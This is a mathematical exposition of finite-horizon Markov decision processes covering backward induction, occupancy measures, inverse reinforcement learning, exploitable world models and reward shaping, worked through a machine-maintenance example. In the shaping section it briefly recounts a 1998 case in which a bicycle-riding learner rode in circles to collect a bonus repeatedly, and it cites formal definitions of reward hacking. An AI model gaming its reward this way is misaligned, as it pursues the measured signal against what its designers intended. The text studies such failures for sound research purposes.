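Brede and Botta (2020), in *On the Correctness of Monadic Backward Induction*, examine what happens when some other summary of uncertain outcomes replaces the expectation. If the summary and the addition of rewards are both monotone, backward induction maximises whatever number the recursion computes. This is a weaker result than it sounds, because that number may differ from the summary of the total reward. Brede and Botta prove that the two agree under three further conditions:

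- The summary of a certain outcome is the outcome itself.
- Summarising in stages gives the same answer as summarising all at once.
- Adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the summary.

Expected value meets all three conditions. The plain average of a list of possible outcomes, without probabilities, is monotone but fails the second condition. Suppose one branch leads to a total of 1 and another leads to either 2 or 3. The average of the three outcomes is 2, but averaging within each branch and then across the branches gives 1.75. Backward induction would maximise this nested average, even if the goal was to maximise the average of all the outcomes.

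Taking the worst case is a different matter. The minimum of a list meets all three conditions, so an operator who cares only about the worst outcome can use the same algorithm with a minimum in place of the expected value. For the two-day machine it gives GH for every $m$ above 0, since hard use on day one guarantees only 1 in total while GH guarantees $1 + m$. (Quantiles such as the median need a different method.)

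### Machine-checked proofs

The proof for finite problems is short, but researchers have found gaps in written proofs of related results. Several groups have therefore checked the theory with proof assistants, programs that verify every logical step of a proof. Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020) used the proof assistant Coq in *CertRL*, which mostly concerns infinite horizons with discounting, where later rewards count for less. They also proved the finite-horizon recursion, in which applying the Bellman maximum to the best value for $n$ steps gives the best value for $n + 1$ steps.

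The theorem in *CertRL* compares only sequences of deterministic rules that depend on the current state, so it leaves out the randomised and history-dependent policies that the proof above covers. Chevallier and Fleuriot (2021) used another proof assistant in *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL*. They based their proof that an optimal policy exists on a written proof, in which they found weaknesses that they repaired for finite problems.

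Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2022), in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, closed the gap in coverage by defining policies as rules that may use the full history and may randomise. They then verified that backward induction gives a deterministic Markov policy that is optimal among all such policies. They also defined value starting from whole sequences of states and actions, as in the definition by expected total reward, whereas the earlier projects had started from the probabilities at each separate step.

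Schäffeler and Abdulaziz also produced a working program and tested it on 47 planning problems with a horizon of 50 steps, allowing four hours and 4 GB of memory for each. It solved 27 using exact fractions. With ordinary rounded arithmetic, which forfeits the formal guarantee, it solved 40, while PRISM, an established unverified program, solved 42. Exact arithmetic therefore accounted for much of the gap between 27 and 42, since exact fractions grow longer as the calculation proceeds. More recently, *TorchLean* (2026) added Markov decision processes to a library for the proof assistant Lean, with proofs of the standard properties of the Bellman equations for discounted problems.

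### All the optimal policies

Backward induction returns one optimal policy, but there may be others. A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state at every step, it gives positive probability only to actions with the highest action value.

If a policy uses only maximising actions from step $t$ onwards, both inequalities in the proof of dominance become equalities, so its value is $v^*_t(s)$. If it gives any probability to a non-maximising action in state $s$ at step $t$, the average in the last line of the proof is strictly below the maximum, so its value there is less than $v^*_t(s)$. Later choices can't make up the difference, because $q^*_t(s,a)$ is already the value of taking $a$ and then continuing optimally.

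At $m = 1/2$, where GH and HH tie, the two-day machine has infinitely many optimal policies. The operator may choose between gentle and hard use on day one with any probabilities, as long as a working machine gets hard use on day two. In the three-day example at $m = 0.6$, every maximum in the table is unique, so there is only one optimal policy, and it is not stationary. Starting from a working machine, hard use on all three days has a value of 2.25, compared with 2.3 for the optimal policy.

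The characterisation also gives a way to turn a randomised optimal policy into a deterministic one. In each state at each step, the deterministic policy takes any one of the actions to which the randomised policy gives positive probability. All of these actions are maximising, so the deterministic policy is optimal too.

### The rest of the order

Backward induction finds the top of the dominance order but does not rank the policies below it. For the two-day machine at $m = 0.8$, it returns GH without comparing GG and HH. Their ranking can't be inferred from the optimal policy either, because GH is optimal both at $m = 0.6$, where HH dominates GG, and at $m = 0.8$, where the two are incomparable, as they are once $m$ passes 0.75.

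One way to compare two policies is to compute each one's values separately. The performance-difference identity, which *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) credits to a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford, also shows where the difference comes from. Take two Markov policies $\pi$ and $\sigma$. The advantage of an action over $\sigma$ is the gain from taking that action once and following $\sigma$ afterwards, compared with following $\sigma$ throughout:

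$$A^\sigma_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, v^\sigma_{t+1}(s') - v^\sigma_t(s).$$

The identity states that the difference in value between the two policies is the expected sum of these advantages along the path that $\pi$ takes:

$$v^\pi_t(s) - v^\sigma_t(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[ \sum_{k=t}^{T} A^\sigma_k(s_k, a_k) \;\Big|\; s_t = s \Big].$$

To derive it, consider any path of states and actions starting from $s_t = s$, and add up the following terms:

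$$\sum_{k=t}^{T} \Big[ r(s_k,a_k) + v^\sigma_{k+1}(s_{k+1}) - v^\sigma_k(s_k) \Big] = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r(s_k,a_k) \;-\; v^\sigma_t(s).$$

Each value of $\sigma$ appears once with each sign and cancels, except for the first, which remains, and the last, which is zero. The average of the right-hand side over the paths that $\pi$ generates is therefore $v^\pi_t(s) - v^\sigma_t(s)$. On the left, averaging over the next state turns each bracket into an advantage.

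The identity shows why GG and HH are incomparable when $m = 0.8$. Relative to HH, gentle use in W has an advantage of $0.8 + 1 - 1.5 = 0.3$ on day one and $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$ on day two. For a machine that starts working, GG's value is higher by the sum of the two, 0.1, which is the difference between 1.6 and 1.5. A machine that starts broken is not in W until day two, so only the second advantage applies and GG's value is 0.2 lower than HH's.

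If every action that $\pi$ may take has a nonnegative advantage over $\sigma$, in every state at every step, then $\pi$ dominates $\sigma$. This condition is not necessary. At $m = 0.4$, GH dominates HG even though gentle use on day one has an advantage of $-0.4$ over HG, because hard use on day two has an advantage of 0.6 and the gentle start guarantees that the machine will be working that day. Looking at one-step advantages without considering how often each state occurs can therefore miss cases of dominance.

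When $\sigma$ is optimal, no advantage is positive, so each one is a loss or zero. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) uses this version, in which a policy's shortfall from the optimum is the expected sum of the losses $v^*_k(s_k) - q^*_k(s_k,a_k)$ along its path. At $m = 0.8$, HG loses 0.3 by using the machine hard on day one. With probability 1/2 the machine survives, and HG then loses another 0.2 by using it gently. The expected loss is $0.3 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2) = 0.4$, which is the difference between the optimal value, 1.8, and HG's value, 1.4.

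The identity is also useful when rewards change. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* considers a learner who repeats the same decision problem with new rewards in each episode. Because only the rewards change, any fixed benchmark policy visits each state at each step with the same probability in every episode. The learner can therefore treat each state at each step as a separate problem and try to do nearly as well as the single action with the highest total advantage there. Weighting the learner's shortfalls in these problems by the benchmark's visit probabilities then limits how far the learner can fall behind the benchmark overall.

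### When the transition probabilities are unknown

Backward induction requires the transition probabilities. An operator who has just bought the machine may not know that hard use breaks it half the time, and can find out only by using it. The number of trials this takes is called the sample complexity.

Chi and colleagues review this problem for a learner who repeats an episode of $T$ steps, with each starting state drawn from the same distribution $\mu$. A common approach is to estimate each transition probability from observed frequencies and run backward induction on the estimates, adding a bonus to the value of any action that the learner has rarely tried. When the learner follows the resulting policy and takes such an action, it either earns high rewards because the action is good or collects data that correct the estimate.

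An algorithm of this kind, Monotonic Value Propagation, recomputes its policy only when the number of visits to some action in some state at some step reaches a power of two. With high probability it finds a policy whose average value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best after about

$$\frac{SAT^3}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ episodes, or } \frac{SAT^4}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ observed transitions,}$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The bound assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that each reward lies between 0 and 1, and that the transition probabilities may differ from step to step. Its order is the best possible. As Chi and colleagues note, even a simulator that let the learner try any action in any state on demand would not improve it.

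Halving the permitted error $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number of episodes needed. Doubling the horizon multiplies that number by eight if $\varepsilon$ stays the same, but longer episodes also have larger total rewards. If $\varepsilon$ is a fixed fraction of the maximum total reward $T$, the number of episodes grows only in proportion to $T$.

The bound also holds for every level of accuracy, including coarse ones that take few episodes to reach. An earlier algorithm, UCBVI, reached the best possible rate only after about $S^3AT^3$ episodes. With 100 states, 10 actions and 50 steps, that is more than a trillion episodes, so its guarantee would mean little in practice. For the same problem and an error of 1 out of a possible total of 50, the newer bound gives about 125 million episodes, before constants and logarithms, which is still far more than anyone could collect with real machines.

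The guarantee applies to the start-average order, not to dominance. At $m = 0.8$, if the two-day machine starts out working only 1 time in 100, HH's average value is 0.003 below GH's, so a learner allowed an error of 0.01 may choose HH, even though HH has a lower value than GH when the machine starts out working. Some of the simulator results that Chi and colleagues describe for discounted problems bound the error in every state, which is possible because a simulator lets the learner sample rare states as often as common ones.

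## What the reward function fixes, and what must be held constant

Raising $m$ from 0.4 to 0.8 reorders the machine's policies, but a sturdier machine or a longer horizon can reorder them too. The reward function therefore determines the order only if the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the horizon $T$ and the rule that a policy's value is its expected sum of rewards all stay the same. Each reward function then gives every policy exactly one value function, and so gives exactly one dominance order, because the recursion for values has no other inputs. The start-average order also needs a fixed distribution of starting states. The order does not determine the reward function, since many reward functions can give the same order.

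Of the inputs that vary between problems, the reward function is also the only one that represents a preference. Two operators can run an experiment to settle a disagreement about how often hard use breaks the machine, but not one about how much a day of gentle use is worth compared with a day of hard use, because that disagreement is about what they want.

The expected-sum rule is a partial exception. Adding rewards treats a unit today and a unit tomorrow as equally good, and averaging the totals over possible outcomes ignores risk. At $m = 0.4$, the expected sum ranks HH first, but an operator who judges policies by their worst outcome ranks GH first. The rule therefore expresses preferences too, but they are the same every time someone uses the standard model.

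*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a decision process without its reward function an "environment" and one without its transition probabilities a "task". In general, ranking policies requires both the reward function and the transition probabilities.

### Value as rewards weighted by visit counts

To separate the contribution of the rewards from everything else, let $d_t^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that the process is in state $s$ at step $t$ and policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ there. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020) point out in *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* that this is also the expected number of visits to that state and action at that step, since a visit can happen at most once in a single step. The numbers $d_t^\pi(s,a)$ are the policy's expected visit counts, or its occupancy measure.

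The expected reward at step $t$ is the sum of $d_t^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all states and actions. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so

$$J_\mu(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s,a} d_t^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

The starting distribution, the transition probabilities and the policy affect the value only through the visit counts. For fixed counts, the value is a linear function of the rewards. The same formula gives $v_t^\pi(s)$ if the process starts in state $s$ at step $t$.

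The machine's rewards don't depend on the day, so we can add up the counts for both days. Starting from a working machine, they are:

| Policy | Gentle uses | Hard uses | Repairs | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GG | 2 | 0 | 0 | $2m$ |
| GH | 1 | 1 | 0 | $1+m$ |
| HG | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | $1+m/2$ |
| HH | 0 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |

Each row of counts adds up to 2, the number of days. A policy's value rises with $m$ at a rate equal to its expected number of gentle uses, so GG moves up from last place to second as $m$ increases, while the value of HH does not change.

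Two policies with the same visit counts tie under every reward function of this kind, even if they behave differently. The operator who tosses a coin on day one and repeats the resulting choice on day two has the same visit counts as the memoryless operator who uses a working machine hard with probability 1/3 on day two. But the first has a 1/4 chance of earning the maximum of 2, and the second has only a 1/12 chance. In *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove that a memoryless policy with matching counts exists even with infinitely many states, under a mild finiteness condition, and stress that the two policies can produce quite different trajectories.

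### Rewards in the objective, dynamics in the constraints

Searching over visit counts instead of policies turns the decision problem into a linear program, which maximises a linear function subject to linear constraints. Weng observes that preferences appear only in the program's objective, and the dynamics of the system only in its constraints.

Weng's program is for an infinite horizon with discounting, and has one unknown for each state and action. With a finite horizon, each step needs its own unknowns, as in the version that Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, give:

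$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{t,s,a} d_t(s,a)\, r(s,a) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a d_1(s,a) = \mu(s), \\
& \sum_a d_{t+1}(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} d_t(s,a)\,P(s,a,s'), \qquad t = 1,\dots,T-1, \\
& d_t(s,a) \ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first constraint matches the counts at step 1 to the starting distribution. The second requires the probability of being in a state at each later step to equal the total probability of moving there from the previous step. If a machine starts in W, the second constraint makes the probability of a repair on day two half the probability of hard use on day one. Changing $m$ alters only the objective, while changing the breakage probability alters only the constraints.

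Every solution to the constraints belongs to some policy, which takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ with probability

$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \frac{d_t(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d_t(s,a')}.$$

If the denominator is zero, the policy never reaches that state, so its action there can be anything. The forgetful operator's 1/3 comes from this formula. On day two the coin-tossing operator uses the machine hard with probability 1/4, and the machine works with probability 3/4, which gives (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3.

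The linear program has a twin, its dual, whose unknowns are values instead of visit counts. The dual minimises the average starting value subject to

$$v_t(s) \ge r(s,a) + \sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,v_{t+1}(s')$$

for every action, and Guo and Laurière show that the solution to the Bellman equations is optimal for it. Here rewards and transition probabilities sit side by side in the same constraints. The two programs have the same optimal value, but only the one in visit counts shows which part of the problem is preference.

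### How pairs of policies divide the space of rewards

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) describes the geometry of the constraints for discounted problems, and the finite-horizon case works the same way. The possible visit counts form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides, whose corners come from deterministic policies. If we plot the expected number of gentle uses against the expected number of hard uses for the machine starting in W, the four policies are the corners of a quadrilateral: GG at (2, 0), GH at (1, 1), HG at (1/2, 1) and HH at (0, 3/2). Randomised policies give the other points in the quadrilateral.

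Rewards of $m$ and 1 define the direction $(m, 1)$ in this picture. Policies further in that direction rank higher, and the best policy is the furthest corner. Raising $m$ turns the direction towards gentle use.

We can also keep the policies fixed and look at the space of reward functions. The difference in value between two policies is

$$J_\mu(\pi) - J_\mu(\sigma) = \sum_{t,s,a} \big(d_t^\pi(s,a) - d_t^\sigma(s,a)\big)\, r(s,a).$$

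Setting this to zero gives the equation of a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a line in a plane. Policy $\pi$ ranks higher on one side, $\sigma$ ranks higher on the other, and they tie on the hyperplane. The hyperplanes for all pairs of deterministic policies divide the space into finitely many regions, and the order of those policies is constant within each region.

Varying $m$ with the other rewards fixed traces a straight line through this space. The machine's four policies make six pairs. Three of these tie only at $m = 0$ or $m = 1$, and the other three tie in between, at 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The line therefore passes through four regions:

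| Range of $m$ | Order from a working machine, best first |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | HH, GH, HG, GG |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | GH, HH, HG, GG |
| 2/3 to 3/4 | GH, HH, GG, HG |
| 3/4 to 1 | GH, GG, HH, HG |

Dominance changes at the same values of $m$. GH and HH differ in value only in W on day one, as do HG and GG, so dominance within these pairs reverses at 1/2 and 2/3. At 3/4, GG and HH become incomparable instead.

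In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) emphasise that gradually changing the rewards can't reverse the order of two policies without first making them tie. They also work out all the regions for a discounted problem with two states and two actions. There are 24 strict orders of its four deterministic policies, and 12 of them correspond to a region.

Randomised policies divide reward functions much more finely by ranking, because they add infinitely many pairs of policies and infinitely many hyperplanes. Between $m = 0.55$ and $m = 0.65$ the order of the four deterministic policies stays the same. But a policy of using the machine gently on day one and then, on day two, hard with probability 3/4 is worth $0.75 + 1.25m$, so it ranks below HH at $m = 0.55$ (1.44 against 1.5) and above it at $m = 0.65$ (1.56 against 1.5). Karwowski and colleagues prove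 that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when they point in the same direction once the components that don't affect comparisons between policies are removed.

### The rewards that make a given policy optimal

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. One of its founding papers, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), characterises all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. These form a convex cone. If a policy is optimal under two reward functions, it is also optimal under their sum and under any positive multiple of either, because the inequalities that compare it with other policies still hold when added or scaled. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) identifies this cone as the normal cone to the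 polytope at the policy's visit counts, which is the set of directions in which no other point of the polytope lies further out.

To see the cones for the machine, let gentle use pay $g$ and hard use pay $h$, where either may be negative, and let repair still pay 0. Backward induction gives:

| Optimal policy | Condition on the rewards |
|---|---|
| HH | $g \le h$ and $g \le h/2$ |
| GH | $h/2 \le g \le h$ |
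| GG | $h \le g$ and $h \le 3g/2$ |
| HG | $3g/2 \le h \le g$ |

The four wedges cover the whole plane and meet at the origin, where all rewards are zero and every policy is optimal. HG is not optimal for any $m$ between 0 and 1, but it is optimal in a wedge where both rewards are negative. At $g = -1$ and $h = -1.2$, HG has a value of $-1.7$ and GG has a value of $-2$. Working has a negative reward here and repair has a reward of zero, so it is better to risk a breakdown on day one for the chance of a day in repair.

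Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the characterisation to finite horizons. A policy is optimal exactly when the actions it takes have zero advantage over it and no other action has a positive one. This leads to a recipe for every reward function in the cone, if rewards may vary by step. Choose any numbers $V_t(s)$, with $V_{T+1}(s) = 0$, and any penalties $c_t(s,a) \ge 0$ that are zero for the actions the policy takes. Then set

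$$r_t(s,a) = V_t(s) - \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V_{t+1}(s') - c_t(s,a).$$

The published formula has a plus sign before the sum, which is apparently a mistake. The numbers $V_t(s)$ become the policy's values, and each penalty is the loss from taking the corresponding action. If every $V_t(s)$ and every penalty is zero, the recipe returns the zero reward function, under which every policy is equally good. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy, and suggest choosing a reward function that separates the observed policy from others as widely as possible.

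The recipe uses the transition probabilities, so the cone depends on the environment. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with an expert who advises a traveller on which path to take. The expert may prefer treasure to a carrot and still recommend the path to the carrot, because the treasure is very hard to reach.

The horizon matters just as much. If an operator uses a working machine hard with one day left, we can infer only that $m$ is at most 1, but the same choice with two days left implies that $m$ is at most 1/2. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore defines what one can infer from an expert's behaviour as a set of pairs, each with a reward function and a horizon.

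### The same rewards in another environment

Suppose hard use breaks the machine with probability $b$ instead of 1/2. From a working machine, HH is then worth $2 - b$, while GH is still worth $1 + m$, so GH is better whenever $b$ exceeds $1 - m$. At $m = 0.4$ and $b = 0.5$, HH is worth 1.5 and GH is worth 1.4. Raising $b$ to 0.7 lowers HH to 1.3 and so ranks GH higher, although the rewards have not changed.

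This comparison assumes that hard use earns a reward of 1 whether or not the machine breaks. If the reward were instead 0 when the machine breaks and 2 when it doesn't, the average would still be 1 at $b = 0.5$ but 0.6 at $b = 0.7$. Averaging the reward over next states is harmless in a fixed environment, but the result depends on that environment's transition probabilities. Moving a reward function to a new environment therefore requires the original, unaveraged version.

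Changing the horizon changes the set of policies as well as their values, since a policy for two days doesn't specify what to do on a third. The rules "always gentle" and "always hard" can be compared across horizons because they apply at any length. With $m = 0.7$, $b = 0.5$ and a machine that starts out working, always hard is worth more for horizons of up to six days (4.22 against 4.2 at six), and always gentle is worth more from seven days on (4.9 against 4.89 at seven). A short horizon favours hard use because the machine starts out working and a breakdown on the last day loses no reward. For the same reason, hard use is always best with one day left. Over a long run, a machine in constant hard use works only two days in three on average, so it earns about 2/3 a day, less than the 0.7 from gentle use.

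Some comparisons hold in every environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an example with two states in which exactly one action in each state earns a reward. If the process can start in either state, then whatever the transition probabilities, a policy that always takes the rewarded action beats one that takes it in only one of the states, which beats one that never takes it.

### When the transition model is wrong

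Programs often plan with a learned estimate of the transition probabilities, called a world model, and errors in this estimate can reverse the order of policies even if the reward function is exactly right. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines two transition models as exploitable if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfies

$$J_P(\pi) > J_P(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{P'}(\pi') > J_{P'}(\pi),$$

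where $P$ and $P'$ are the two models and the rewards are the same in both. An operator who believes $b = 0.5$ when it is really 0.7 is in this position at $m = 0.4$. Planning with the wrong model leads to HH, which is actually worth 0.1 less than GH. The definition copies one that Skalse and colleagues gave for reward hacking, in which the rewards are wrong instead.

The paper's main theorem covers stationary policies in discounted problems. It applies to any set of policies that contains some policy and all small adjustments to its action probabilities. On such a set, every pair of transition models is exploitable unless both rank the policies the same way or one makes them all tie. Restricting attention to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent exploitation, because those sets also contain a policy and all small adjustments to it.

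The proof is harder than for wrong rewards because values are linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. For instance, hard use on three days in a row has value $3 - 2b + b^2$, which is not linear in $b$. The proof instead uses how the value under each model changes with the action probabilities. If some small change to these probabilities raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies before and after the change form an inverted pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the two models must rank the policies in the same order.

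When policies may depend on the history, the paper gives a simpler proof, adapted from Skalse and colleagues, that also works for a fixed horizon. Suppose two models never invert a pair, and neither makes all policies tie. Then some policy is best under both models and some policy is worst under both. Let the decision maker toss a biased coin at the start, following the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise. The value of this mixture increases linearly with $\lambda$ under each model, so any policy $\pi$ ties with the mixture at some $\lambda_1$ under the first model and some $\lambda_2$ under the second. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ differed, a mixture with $\lambda$ between them would rank above $\pi$ under one model and below it under the other, contradicting the assumption that no pair is inverted. So $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2$ for every policy, and the two models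 give the same order.

So even an error that keeps the deterministic policies in the same order will reverse the order of some pair that includes a stochastic policy. At $m = 0.4$, the machine's four deterministic policies have the same order at $b = 0.4$ as at $b = 0.5$. But the policy of gentle use on day one, then hard use on day two with probability 0.7, is worth 1.22 in both cases, while HG is worth 1.24 at $b = 0.4$ and 1.2 at $b = 0.5$, so the order of these two policies reverses.

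An inversion this small hardly matters, so the paper also defines a graded version. Two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they disagree about some pair of policies by more than $\varepsilon$ in each direction. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states after the same action. In a discounted problem with discount factor $\gamma$, the effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$. The paper proves that the models are not $\varepsilon$-exploitable if the effective horizon is no longer than

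$$\tfrac12\Big(1+\varepsilon+\sqrt{\tfrac{4\varepsilon}{\delta}+(1-\varepsilon)^2}\,\Big).$$

It calls this limit the safe horizon. Every longer horizon is unsafe for at least one pair of models with the same $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the safe horizon is 11 steps, and reducing $\delta$ to 0.0001 extends it to 101. Planning about ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

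A similar bound holds for a fixed horizon $T$. Switching from one model to the other only at step $t$ changes the expected later rewards by at most $\delta(T - t)$, because those rewards total between 0 and $T - t$. Summed over all steps, a policy's value changes by at most $\delta T(T-1)/2$. If the two models rank two policies in opposite orders, the gaps between the policies under the two models add up to at most twice this amount, so the smaller gap is at most $\delta T(T-1)/2$. For the two-day machine with $b$ equal to 0.5 in one model and 0.7 in the other, $\delta$ and the bound are both 0.2. The actual gap between GH and HH at $m = 0.4$ is 0.1 under each model, in opposite directions.

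## Changes to the reward that leave the order unchanged

Measuring a machine's output in grams instead of kilograms multiplies every reward by 1,000 and leaves the order of policies unchanged. A fixed payment per day, or a bonus for reaching some state, can preserve the order in one problem and reverse two policies in another. A large family of changes preserves the order when rewards may differ from step to step. In the machine example, almost none do if the reward must be the same at every step, and any change in $m$, however small, reorders some pair of policies once we include randomised ones.

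### Scaling the rewards and adding a constant

Multiplying every reward by a positive number $\lambda$ multiplies every value by $\lambda$, because the recursion for values uses only sums and weighted averages. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises $v_t(s)$ under every policy by $c(T-t+1)$, or $c$ times the number of steps left. So neither change affects which of two policies has the higher value in a given state at a given step, and the dominance order and the start-average order stay the same.

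Weng combines the two changes in one lemma and concludes that one can always set the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1. The machine example already uses this scale. Suppose a day of hard use earns \$500, a day of gentle use earns \$380 and a day of repair costs \$100. Adding 100 to each reward and dividing by 600 gives 1, 0.8 and 0, which are the rewards in the machine example with $m = 0.8$. Varying $m$ therefore covers every case in which hard use pays more than gentle use and gentle use pays more than repair.

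The proof for the constant needs all episodes to have the same length, and Weng notes that the result fails if the process can enter a state where no action is taken. Suppose a breakdown ends the episode instead of leading to a day of repair. At $m = 0.4$ and starting from a working machine, HH is still worth 1.5 and GH is still worth 1.4. But GH always collects two rewards, while HH collects two with probability 1/2 and otherwise only one. Adding $c$ to every reward gives

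$$\text{GH}: 1.4 + 2c, \qquad \text{HH}: 1.5 + 1.5c,$$

so GH overtakes HH as soon as $c$ exceeds 0.2. The constant has become a payment for keeping the machine alive. A negative constant does the opposite: below $-0.4$ it lifts HG above GH, because a breakdown on day one now spares the operator a loss on day two. To keep the order, the designer has to go on paying $c$ on the days after the breakdown, up to the horizon.

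### Potential shaping and the state at the end

Designers often add rewards to guide a learning program towards a goal it would rarely reach by chance, a practice known as reward shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a well-known failure from 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly.

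In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer chooses a number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and adds the change in potential, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, to the reward for each transition. Riding in a circle then earns nothing, because the potential ends up where it began. Over a whole path from step $t$ to the end, the intermediate terms cancel:

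$$\sum_{k=t}^{T}\big[\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big] = \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

The term $\Phi(s_t)$ is the same for every policy, but the other term depends on the state in which the process ends, which differs between policies. This final term shrinks to zero with discounting and an infinite horizon, and it is the same for every policy in a task with a single end state. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that these are the cases the 1999 proof covers. With a fixed horizon, the final term remains and can differ between policies.

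For the machine, let the potential be 1 in B and 0 in W. A breakdown then earns a bonus of 1, and the following repair costs 1. But nobody repairs a machine that breaks on the last day, so that bonus is never paid back. At $m = 0.4$, starting from W:

| Policy | Original value | Probability of ending in B | Value after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 1.5 | 1/4 | 1.75 |
| GH | 1.4 | 1/2 | 1.9 |
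| HG | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| GG | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

GH always has a working machine to risk on day two, so it ends in B twice as often as HH and moves ahead of it. But shaping can change the gap between two policies by at most the difference between the highest and lowest potential, however long the horizon is. In a long task, a potential with a small range may therefore reverse only the order of policies whose values are close.

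In 2017, Grześ proposed the standard fix, setting the potential after the last step to zero. Forbes and colleagues observe that this makes the potential depend on time. The reward then depends on time too. In the machine example, hard use now gives an average reward of 1.5 on day one but only 1 on day two, because a breakdown on day two no longer adds any reward. HH is still worth $1.5 + \tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(-1) = 1.5$, and GH is still worth $0.4 + 1 = 1.4$.

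Once the potential may change at the last step, it may as well change at every step. Let $\Phi_t(s)$ be any numbers with $\Phi_{T+1}(s) = 0$, and set

$$r'_t(s,a) = r_t(s,a) + \sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s).$$

Then every policy has value $v'_t(s) = v_t(s) - \Phi_t(s)$ under the new rewards. The proof is a backward induction in which the potentials of the next state cancel:

$$v'_t(s) = r_t(s,a) + \sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\big[\Phi_{t+1}(s') + v_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_{t+1}(s')\big] - \Phi_t(s) = v_t(s) - \Phi_t(s).$$

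(For a randomised policy, we average over its actions.) All policies lose the same amount in any given state at any given step, so dominance and the start-average order stay the same. Comparisons between different starting states can change. At $m = 0.8$, GG from a working machine is worth 1.6 and HH from a broken one is worth 1, but a potential of 1 in W on day one lowers the first value to 0.6, below the second. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is the special case $\Phi_t(s) = -c(T-t+1)$.

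Bahrpeyma credits the step-dependent version to Devlin and Kudenko (2012) and states the conditions it needs. The final potential must not depend on what the decision maker did, though it can be nonzero. If a program learns its potentials during training, the designer has to impose this condition, because learning alone won't ensure it. The potential added on arriving in a state must also be the one subtracted on leaving it. Some learning programs store transitions and reuse them. If such a program updates the arrival potential of a stored transition but not the departure potential, the terms no longer cancel.

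Equivalent rewards can differ in how easily a program learns from them, which is the reason for shaping. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for a learner that keeps its value estimates in a table, a fixed potential has the same effect as starting the estimates at $\Phi(s)$ instead of zero, provided the learner picks actions only by comparing estimates within a state. Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 experiment with neural networks in which shifting the whole potential by a constant measurably improved learning, although the shift adds the same amount to every policy's return.

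### The complete set of equivalent rewards

For discounted problems with an infinite horizon, Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no changes other than those above always preserve the order. If every state is reachable, two reward functions give the same start-average order over all stationary policies exactly when positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution over next states can turn the first into the second.

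Redistribution means changing $r(s,a,s')$ without changing its average over $s'$, so the reward for a transition that never occurs can be anything. These changes disappear when we write the reward as $r(s,a)$. For this reason, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, criticise earlier work for using only that form.

The proof is by counting dimensions. With $S$ states and $A$ actions in each, a policy's average value is a weighted sum of $SA$ rewards, where the weights are its discounted visit counts. Because visit counts must be consistent with the transition probabilities, the counts of all policies together span a space of dimension only $S(A-1)+1$. That leaves $S-1$ independent ways to change the rewards without changing any policy's average value. Potentials that average zero over the starting states give $S-1$ independent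 changes of this kind, so they account for all of them. Potentials with a different average add the same constant to every policy's average value, and the remaining order-preserving changes come from multiplying the rewards by a positive constant.

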